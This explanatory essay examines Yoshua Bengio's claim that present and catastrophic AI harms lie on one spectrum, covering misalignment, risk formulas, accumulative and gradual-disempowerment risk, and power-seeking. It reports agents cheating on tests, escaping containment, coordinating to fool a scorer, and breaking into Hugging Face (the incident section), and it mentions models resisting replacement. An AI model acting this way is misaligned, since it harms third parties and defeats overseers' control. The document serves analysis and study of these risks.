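# Catastrophic AI risk, everyday AI harms, and the use of safe AI to protect human rights and institutions

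## The claim that all AI harms belong to one spectrum

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to mass death or to severe, widespread damage to human rights and democracy. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harm is the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy or encouragement of self-harm. Some people who work on present harm see talk of catastrophe as competing with it for public attention.

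Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued in 2023 that catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms belong together. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. In March 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Two months later he endorsed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with both the letter and the statement.

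Bengio set out his position in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a June 2023 dialogue in which he answers a sceptic's objections, and in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay published in the *Journal of Democracy* that autumn. The FAQ states the claim most briefly, describing catastrophic outcomes as "part of a spectrum of harms and risks". He argues that investment and oversight should reduce them all, to protect human rights and humanity, and that safe AI systems might help.

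This amounts to four claims:

- AI harms are continuous, from biased software up to extinction.
- The same oversight (outside checks such as audits, tests, reporting duties and legal liability) can work against all of them.
- Human rights belong at the centre of the rules.
- Safe AI can help defend people against dangerous AI.

Bengio hedged the claim about defence with a "possibly", and in the FAQ he added that he would not trust such defences alone.

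A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Audits might catch both a biased hiring tool and a system that helps build a bioweapon, even if the two had little else in common. The word "spectrum" is also loose, because almost any harms can be ranked by severity. House fires and nuclear wars both kill people, but fire inspections don't prevent nuclear war. Shared oversight makes sense only if the harms also share a cause or a point at which inspectors can step in. Bengio proposes misalignment as the shared cause.

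### Misalignment and the three kinds of harm

Misalignment is a gap between what people want from an AI system and what the system in effect pursues. In the essay, Bengio explains it through contracts. One party relies on another to reach an objective but cannot write down everything it expects, because too many situations might arise. A capable partner can then follow the instructions literally while defeating their purpose. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from May 2023, uses corporations as an everyday example. Society wants useful goods without harm, but it instructs firms to maximise profit within the law. Some firms then find it cheaper to pollute and pay the fine.

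The essay divides AI harms into three kinds, according to whether anyone intended the harm and who is at odds with whom.

Deliberate misuse is the use of AI as a weapon or to commit crimes. For example, a fraudster might clone an executive's voice and order an employee to transfer money. The software does what its user wants, so the misalignment is between the user and society.

Unintended harm by users is damage that people do with AI without meaning to. For example, a company might screen job applications with software trained on its past hiring decisions, and the software might mark down women whom the company would have wanted to interview.

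Loss of control means that an AI system escapes its operators' control, typically because someone gave it a strong goal to preserve itself or because it developed one. Such a system might copy itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off. It would then be in conflict with its operators and everyone else. People could cause this deliberately or by accident.

Bengio uses the term "rogue AI" for a powerful AI system that pursues dangerous goals, whether or not a human intended it. The term therefore covers a system that follows a terrorist's orders as well as one that follows nobody's. In his view the likeliest rogue AIs are agents, AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal, as opposed to only answering questions. The step from one to the other can be short. In 2023 a program called Auto-GPT turned ChatGPT into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and acting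 on the answers. (Bengio's later design, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build an AI without goals of its own.)

Misalignment explains unintended harm and loss of control better than it explains misuse. A fraudster's conflict with society is ordinary crime, and software that followed the fraudster's wishes more faithfully would make the fraud easier. Better alignment reduces misuse only if the system is aligned with society at large and so refuses harmful requests. Bengio also defines unintended harm but devotes the rest of the essay to misuse and loss of control, although discrimination, the standard example of present harm, falls under neither.

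### The categories of the International AI Safety Report 2026

The more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), from a project that Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report sorts the risks into three categories, which only partly match the essay's three kinds.

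| Category | Risks it contains | Closest kind in Bengio's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Deliberate misuse |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers and actions; loss of control | Unintended harm by users; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; weakening of human autonomy | None |

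Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.) Misalignment, at least in the narrow sense, explains these risks poorly, because a tool that does exactly what its buyers want can still reduce the demand for junior writers. In the FAQ, Bengio broadens the concept to cover such cases by including companies whose incentives do not match society's needs. Misalignment then includes most failures of markets and politics, and is less useful for working out how to build safer software.

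Bengio and colleagues note that their categories overlap, and manipulation is an example. Criminals use AI-generated messages to trick people into giving them money. Companion apps that developers have tuned to keep users engaged can foster dependence, though nobody intended harm. An AI system that had escaped human control could use the same persuasive skill to evade its overseers. The same capability can therefore contribute to all three of the essay's kinds of harm, which is good support for the claim that they belong to one spectrum.

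There is also laboratory evidence that small failures and feared large ones can arise in similar ways. In one experiment described in the 2026 report, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, without making them more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In both cases the system had learned a substitute for the goal people intended.

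In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio applies this reasoning to current products. Developers reward AI systems for answers that people approve of, and flattery often wins more approval than truth. They also train agents by trial and error to complete tasks, which can reward cheating. Bengio suggests that these methods, together with the imitation of human writing, may explain both why chatbots flatter users and why agents in the preceding months escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the post includes no experiment that tests them against others.

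The 2026 report is more cautious than its chair about placing all AI harms on one spectrum. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three things at once: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from the unwanted behaviour of existing systems and say it is unclear whether that behaviour foreshadows it. Their evidence ends in December 2025, before the agent incidents. Those incidents make existing systems look closer to loss of control, since the agents combined several of the relevant abilities outside a staged demonstration. They still don't meet the definition, because people could investigate them afterwards.

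The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition included, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It names a United Nations scientific panel as one of the bodies that consider these broader concerns. It still covers some present harms, including fraud and sexual deepfakes. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them.

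Bengio's own emphasis has moved in the same direction. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He did not list discrimination or other unintended harms. The Council deals with international security, so the speech is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, and the remedies he proposed there (licences, incident reports and compulsory liability insurance) could also help against smaller harms. But claiming that all harms form one spectrum does not guarantee that all of them receive attention.

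### Why damage to democracy counts as a catastrophe

In the FAQ, Bengio counts severe harm to human rights and democracy as catastrophic even if few people die, partly because he considers human rights and democracy valuable in themselves. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he described people's ability to control their own future as a human right that needs defending.

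He also thinks that AI could make the loss hard to undo. Democracies have turned into dictatorships before, but he writes that AI would add surveillance through cameras and online monitoring, automated policing, and military weapons. A government with these tools would depend less on its citizens' cooperation. If it could hold power indefinitely, the damage would meet the definition of existential risk even without mass killing.

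The other argument is that dictatorships make deadly accidents with AI more likely. Bengio compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on the single explanation that best fits its data and ignores all others. He compares democratic debate to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible explanation before reaching a decision. He adds that authoritarian rulers put their own power ahead of the population's safety. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, and Bengio does not compare the safety records of democracies and dictatorships. He also complains in the later post that technology lobbyists have blocked or weakened AI laws in many countries, so democratic checks on AI can fail too.

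Some measures against rogue AI, such as mass surveillance or strict limits on who may build powerful systems, could themselves concentrate power. Because Bengio's definition of catastrophe includes severe damage to democracy as well as deaths, he counts this concentration of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right rather than a side effect. He proposes a network of independent laboratories in several democracies partly to contain that risk. But his definition is vague, since he sets no threshold for when damage to democracy becomes severe, and people could disagree about whether one manipulated election would qualify.

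### A formula for the chance of catastrophe

The FAQ opens with a poll in which Bengio asks experts on AI and policy to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming society makes no relevant change to its rules. "Superhuman" here means better than humans at a vast array of tasks.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
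- **B:** If A is true, someone will intentionally tell such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

With PA, PB, PC and PD as the four probabilities, the chance of catastrophe is roughly:

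PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them does. The last factor, 1 − PD, is the chance that defences fail.

Bengio left the values to his readers. The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula behaves. PA is 0.5 throughout.

| Invented case | PB | PC | PD | Chance of catastrophe |
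|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Oversight halves PB and PC | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Better defence raises PD | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.035 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Better defence reduces risk more than oversight in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Raising PD from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the chance that defence fails to a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.1, while oversight halves PB and PC, which lowers the middle factor from 0.7 to 0.4. Each measure also removes less risk in absolute terms once the other is in place. Better defence lowers the risk by 0.105 on its own, but by 0.06 when added after oversight.

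Bengio says that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is correct if the restriction divides both PB and PC by 1,000, since the total in the example then falls by a factor of about 780. A real restriction might achieve less, because the people most determined to cause harm are the most likely to get around it.

The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may not be, because loose access to powerful systems would make both more likely. With the starting values, the result could range from 0.10, if C happened only when B did, to 0.18, if they never happened together. The formula also uses a single PD for every kind of attack, although defences that stop a computer virus may do nothing against a biological one.

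The table uses the formula to compare remedies, which goes beyond its original purpose. Bengio wrote it for a world without new rules, and D refers to existing defences. A remedy aimed at one factor can also change others. Research on defensive AI could speed up the arrival of superhuman systems and so raise PA, and Bengio warns in the essay that a defensive AI could turn rogue, which would raise PC.

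No one has measurements to put into the formula either. Bengio advised averaging the result over many experts' answers, and in the FAQ he gave his own 95% interval for the arrival of superhuman AI as 5 to 20 years, which leaves PA very uncertain. In the later post, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He calls such figures an important signal but not enough to drive policy on their own. Extinction-level harm is also narrower than his idea of catastrophe, which includes the loss of democracy. The formula does not include present harms, so a fall in discrimination or fraud would change its result only if it also changed one of the four probabilities.

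## How everyday harms can lead to catastrophes

Researchers have proposed four connections between everyday harms and catastrophes. Everyday harms and catastrophes may have a common cause. A fault may do more damage as AI systems gain power and access. Everyday harms may accumulate until society cannot absorb another shock. And current AI may weaken people's protection against other dangers, such as pandemics and war.

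### A common cause

The rewards that Bengio suspects of causing flattery and cheating are proxies, or measurable substitutes for what developers want. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

The training process that produces everyday harms can produce more serious ones as AI becomes more capable. Bengio explains in his September 2026 post that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and that the finished system behaves as if rewards were still coming. A larger model trained for longer is better at finding whatever scores well. A weak chatbot might win approval by agreeing with its user, while a stronger one might hide its mistakes from the people who check its work, if that is easier than avoiding them. Bengio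 adds that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and do not imply consciousness.

Bengio also expects such systems to develop instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. Staying in operation is one, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task. He suggests that this may explain why models resisted replacement in some experiments. Imitation may also contribute, since self-preservation is a common theme in the human writing that models learn from.

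Developers could interrupt the process by choosing better proxies, checking results in ways the system cannot influence, or training systems without such rewards. Thorstad thinks part of the problem may shrink anyway. Language models interpret instructions far better than the agent with the bucket did, so developers no longer have to reduce a goal to one crude number.

The evidence for a common cause is fairly good for the less severe harms. In the experiment where human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate, rewarding the systems for approval led them to give misleading answers, though nobody had asked for these. It is still debated whether the same cause would lead a much more capable system to deceive its overseers over months.

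Two harms can share a cause without one leading to the other. If a developer used a filter to suppress flattery, the reward that produced it would remain, and the risk of deception would be unchanged. The developer would have to change the training to reduce both.

### Growth in scale

A fault that is a nuisance in one system can be a disaster in another. A chatbot that misreads a request to tidy up some files gives the user a useless answer, but an agent with permission to delete files could erase a company's records by making the same mistake. Customers give agents more access to make them more useful, and operators can run thousands of copies at once. Operators could limit the damage by restricting permissions, isolating agents from one another, and extending access only after tests.

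Several organisations have ranked such events by severity. In its report *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These scales are useful for deciding which events need attention first, but showing that minor events grow into major ones takes evidence from actual cases.

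### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

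OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated, and it had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered that they could reach one another. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

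Within hours the agents had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the automated scorer because they wrongly believed it would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. One agent acted as coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the results.

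The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of other test runs, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and, it seems, less to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board at the height of the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

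These findings fit the common-cause explanation well. Training had rewarded the agents for completing tasks, and they kept pursuing a passing score long after many had concluded that their own task was impossible. They also tried to deceive an evaluator, though a limited one. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that wrote about altering their records always aimed to trick the automated scorer, not people.

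Bengio argues that the agents coordinated because cooperation makes sense for reward-seeking agents whenever their goals overlap. Agents with impossible tasks all needed the same trick, so sharing research helped each of them. Overlapping goals less easily explain why some agents risked their own scores. Some of these had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. For others, imitation of human writing, which is full of people helping their group, may be a better explanation than reward. Bengio counts imitation among the causes, but if it explains more of the behaviour, rewarding a bad proxy explains less of it. A direct test would be to train a comparable model without the suspect rewards and see whether the behaviour disappears, but the investigation was too short for that.

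The incident is stronger evidence that a small harm can grow in scale. A single chatbot that cheats on a test harms almost nobody, but here a similar tendency in hundreds of cooperating agents with a route to the internet led to a break-in at another company. The investigators also think that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a long time, would probably not have reached some of the milestones that the group did. Tests of one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what many agents can do together.

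The investigation covered only one week of activity and did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment from the company.

There were other such cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer at level 2 of the institute's severity scale. They involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, an Anthropic agent manipulated people during a cybersecurity test that the UK government's AI Security Institute had permitted.

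The economist Joshua Gans had long argued for waiting for evidence of harm before slowing AI development. In *It's worse* (2026), he wrote that the investigators' findings were that evidence. The journalist Glyn Moody, in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), objects that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it like a person. Bengio's account partly meets this objection because he traces the behaviour to companies' training choices and holds the companies accountable.

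If training is the cause, stronger barriers around the agents will help only temporarily. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Counts of loss-of-control incidents

A few striking cases cannot show whether such behaviour is becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tries to measure this through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the AI Security Institute funds. The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that deception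 and misalignment were also getting worse.

The observatory finds its cases in reports that users post on the social network X. Its total therefore depends on how many people use agents and how many of them post about failures. News of that summer's incidents may have led more people to post. Without knowing how many tasks agents performed in June and July, nobody can tell from the total whether each task became riskier.

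The observatory's definition is also broad. It includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not by itself count as loss of control. Other methods give very different totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of all kinds of harm from AI, added 148 incidents from May through July. The observatory's figures are reasonable evidence that users now encounter such failures often, but weak evidence of how fast the failures are increasing.

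### Accumulation

Unlike common causes and growing scale, which concern faults in AI systems, accumulation concerns the society around them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Decisive risk is the possibility that an existential catastrophe happens in one abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a harmful goal and that nobody can stop. Accumulative risk is the possibility that disruptions that would not be existential alone, caused by many different AI systems, gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

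Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. By then deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to cut power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because few people trust official information, and they are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate with other countries. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

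The process starts with ordinary harms and continues because each harm makes the others harder to repair. It would stop if society recovered between shocks. Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring how harms combine so that governments can act before the harms reach a critical threshold, but she leaves it to later research to determine where such thresholds lie.

Real systems sometimes fail in this way. A trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. However, the scenario's trigger is an attack on three continents' electricity, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The earlier harms mostly explain why society fails to recover. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that societies are now more closely connected, and she cites COVID-19 as an example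 of how quickly a crisis can spread. But the world recovered from COVID-19 without a general collapse, so it is better evidence that crises can spread quickly than that they can cause permanent ruin.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires no attack and perhaps no obvious harm. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. If AI replaced human work and thought, that dependence would weaken, and people would lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it from them.

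People influence the economy by earning and spending money. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for more than a century. A company that replaces workers with AI may gain an advantage, and competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, people have less power to decide what the economy produces. They might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while losing their share of decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities such as food and land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

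Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and spread much of what people read, a harmful idea could survive with few human supporters. AI companions could also become people's main source of news and advice.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments provided education and extended political rights partly because they needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and defence would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even if elections continued, citizens would have little besides their votes to bargain with.

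Voters could try to protect jobs by law, and a culture that valued human work could support them. But companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, weakening both defences. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people have lost and finding ways to protect what remains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy outside AI development, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

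This account rests mainly on argument. Its strongest support is historical evidence that governments have given citizens rights when they needed citizens' cooperation. Labour's stable share of output shows how much people still matter to the economy, and a long fall in that share would be an early sign that the argument was right. The account gives limited support to the idea that everyday and catastrophic harms lie on one spectrum, because the process it describes can happen without any fault that a safety test would catch. A government could eliminate biased software and chatbot flattery and still allow gradual disempowerment.

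Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. In real societies, people who lose income or rights form movements, elect new governments and sometimes fight. Jedlička argues that both accounts include feedback that increases the danger but none that reduces it. This is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. Still, neither account explains when resistance would succeed. Jedlička adds that resistance may not keep society safe, because major conflict over AI could itself be disruptive and could begin before any very advanced system exists.

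### Weakened protection against other dangers

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that it did not start. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

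As an example of a risk factor, suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in some period is 1%, and poorer cooperation raises it to 1.5%. If AI caused the decline in cooperation, then AI added half a percentage point of risk, even if no AI system had anything to do with the disease.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe two main ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe. First, it can damage the information people rely on, through feeds that favour divisive content and through convincing fakes, which also make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Second, it can change who holds power. A race between countries to develop AI could make them less willing to cooperate, divert money from dealing with other threats and raise the risk of nuclear war. Like Bengio, they warn that surveillance could help make a repressive government permanent. They add that misinformation slows action on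 climate change and that training AI models uses a lot of energy.

Their pandemic example connects a present harm to a catastrophe. The table lists each step, the support for it, and a way people could interrupt it.

| Step | Support | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies use AI to choose the posts that keep people on the site longest, which favours anger and alarm | Well documented | Different ranking rules |
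| False claims about a disease and its vaccines spread | Seen during COVID-19 | Quick corrections from people whom users trust |
| Fewer people trust health authorities, and politicians cannot agree on measures | Partly seen during COVID-19, though AI's share of the blame is unclear | Health services that build trust between outbreaks |
| A much deadlier disease appears, either naturally or because someone made it, perhaps with AI's help | Natural outbreaks are certain to recur; the role of AI was speculative in 2022 | Controls on dangerous materials and early detection |
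| Too few people isolate or accept vaccines, and the disease kills far more people than it would have | Inferred from COVID-19 | Vaccines and protective equipment ready in advance |
| Food supplies and governments fail, and society never recovers | Argument only | Reserves and plans for keeping essential services running |

The path reaches a catastrophe at the fifth step, mass death, and an existential catastrophe only at the sixth, permanent collapse. The evidence is strongest for the early steps and weakest for the sixth.

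Even in the early steps, the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. People spread rumours about vaccines long before social media, and politicians can lose the public's trust for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how many people refused vaccines because of AI-ranked feeds. They also deliberately exclude most of AI's benefits, including its possible use in responding to such dangers, so their paper shows how AI could make other dangers worse but not whether it raises or lowers the total risk. Later experiments on AI persuasion measure one part of the process, the effect of AI-written arguments on opinion.

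The argument nevertheless depends on fewer assumptions than most others about AI catastrophe. It does not require superintelligence or an AI with dangerous goals, and people can act on the first three steps now for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Sudden jumps in capability

If AI ability rose very quickly, people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Kulveit and colleagues note that most scenarios of AI takeover assume something like this, either through a rapid increase in capability or through a coordinated betrayal by many AI systems. A capable system with harmful goals might also behave well until nobody could stop it. In that case, a lack of past incidents would not be evidence of safety, and work on smaller incidents would give little protection.

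The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence on both sides, because the agents' behaviour grew from smaller beginnings, but outsiders could not learn from them in time. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the full report that OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Moody describes how agents took over an old German-language wiki for the same purpose and copied an administrator's name. OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki for months before the public did.

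The final stage was also fast, with hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face less than three days after the first message on the board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning and "might be the last one we get". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues instead that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Both are forecasts, and one incident is not enough to show which is right. A warning helps only if it comes before the disaster, someone notices it, and the people who could act hear about it.

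### Minor incidents and rare disasters

Small incidents would be a poor guide to large ones even if capability increased slowly. Slips and falls are common in chemical plants, but counting them does little to predict explosions, which have different causes. Similarly, most of the failures that users report on X may come from careless mistakes, while a disaster might require a capable system, a harmful goal and weak security all at once. A company could halve its careless mistakes without making that combination less likely.

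As an alternative to counting incidents, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) applies a safety engineering method from industries where failures can kill people. Analysts map who controls a system and look for how that control could fail, including in ways that have never caused an accident. Such an analysis could find a weak point before it causes an incident, but this depends on the analysts thinking of the right failures.

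Small incidents are most useful for showing how a failure works. One well-investigated break-in, with the agents' messages and reasoning available, provides more evidence about the common-cause explanation than hundreds of brief posts.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

The argument that advanced AI would seek power starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as money or computing power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the usual argument needs two further claims: that many AI systems would pursue power because it is useful, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity.

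He compares this with his own interest in money. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. A system could also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalued green tea. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that a system would care so little about people that it would accept their loss of control for almost any gain.

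Researchers have tried to fill this gap with mathematical arguments. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues used a simplified model to argue that, for most possible rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies that such results do not establish the extreme form of power-seeking. Developers also do not choose rewards at random, so a result about most possible rewards may not apply to the ones they use. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, makes a broader objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), which calls the concept too vague to yield useful predictions and criticises its use to explain the Hugging Face attack.

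Thorstad also points out that language models understand moral rules. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person a tumour in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about how agents will act, because a model gives up nothing when it answers a hypothetical question. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

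The same incident supports Thorstad's point about degree. The agents gained unauthorised access and resources, which is a form of power-seeking, but they sought them for a test score. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents aimed to control people or keep power after the test. The claim that such behaviour could lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment still rests on argument rather than observation.

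Thorstad's objection applies mainly to decisive risk and to the more extreme predictions about a common cause. It does not apply to accumulation or weakened protection, because neither requires an AI system to seek power. A fraudster can damage trust with a tool that has no goals, and a government can rely on AI instead of its citizens even if every system follows its instructions.

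## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

Present harms and catastrophic risks may be connected and still compete for attention, money and lawmakers' time. Before ChatGPT was released, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, worried that stories about superintelligence could draw people away from more pressing problems. Many more critics raised this concern in mid-2023, after leading scientists and company executives signed the statement on extinction risk.

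### The distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions from the press of the argument that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. At a human rights conference in June 2023, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, described talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and she questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that a superintelligent system with no regard for human values was very unlikely, and that putting all the focus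 on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

A *Nature* editorial from June 2023 gave more detail on how the distraction might work. The philosopher Huw Price quotes it at length and criticises it in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). In the passages he quotes, the editorial says the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also says such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* makes a similar case and also cites environmental damage, including the water that data centres use for cooling.

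The argument is strongest when it does not assume bad faith. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on superintelligence has one less week to spend on biased benefits software. AI company executives know most about the next generation of models, so governments ask them for advice, while people harmed by current products may never get a meeting. Rules for systems that do not exist yet also cost companies little today.

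The argument makes four factual claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- The public worries less about present harms.
- Money moves away from work on them.
- Company executives gain influence over policy.
- Lawmakers regulate future systems and neglect current ones.

Calling catastrophic risk a distraction from present harms also implies that it is no more serious than they are. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Because leading AI scientists consider the risk real, he thinks *Nature* needed far stronger grounds to dismiss it. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show how much attention the risk should get or whether present harms would get less as a result. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, and he recommends that the same community work on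 both problems.

### Bengio's reply

Bengio calls the objection "a very important point" and agrees that present harms need attention. But he denies that people have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe, and asks whether anyone should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts.

The comparison works well for prevention, because cutting greenhouse gas emissions helps with both problems. It works less well for protection, because a government has to pay for sea walls and water supplies separately, and money spent on one is not available for the other. The comparison therefore shows that ignoring either problem would be foolish, but not that attention to one leaves the other unaffected. It also depends on AI harms having a common remedy, as climate harms do.

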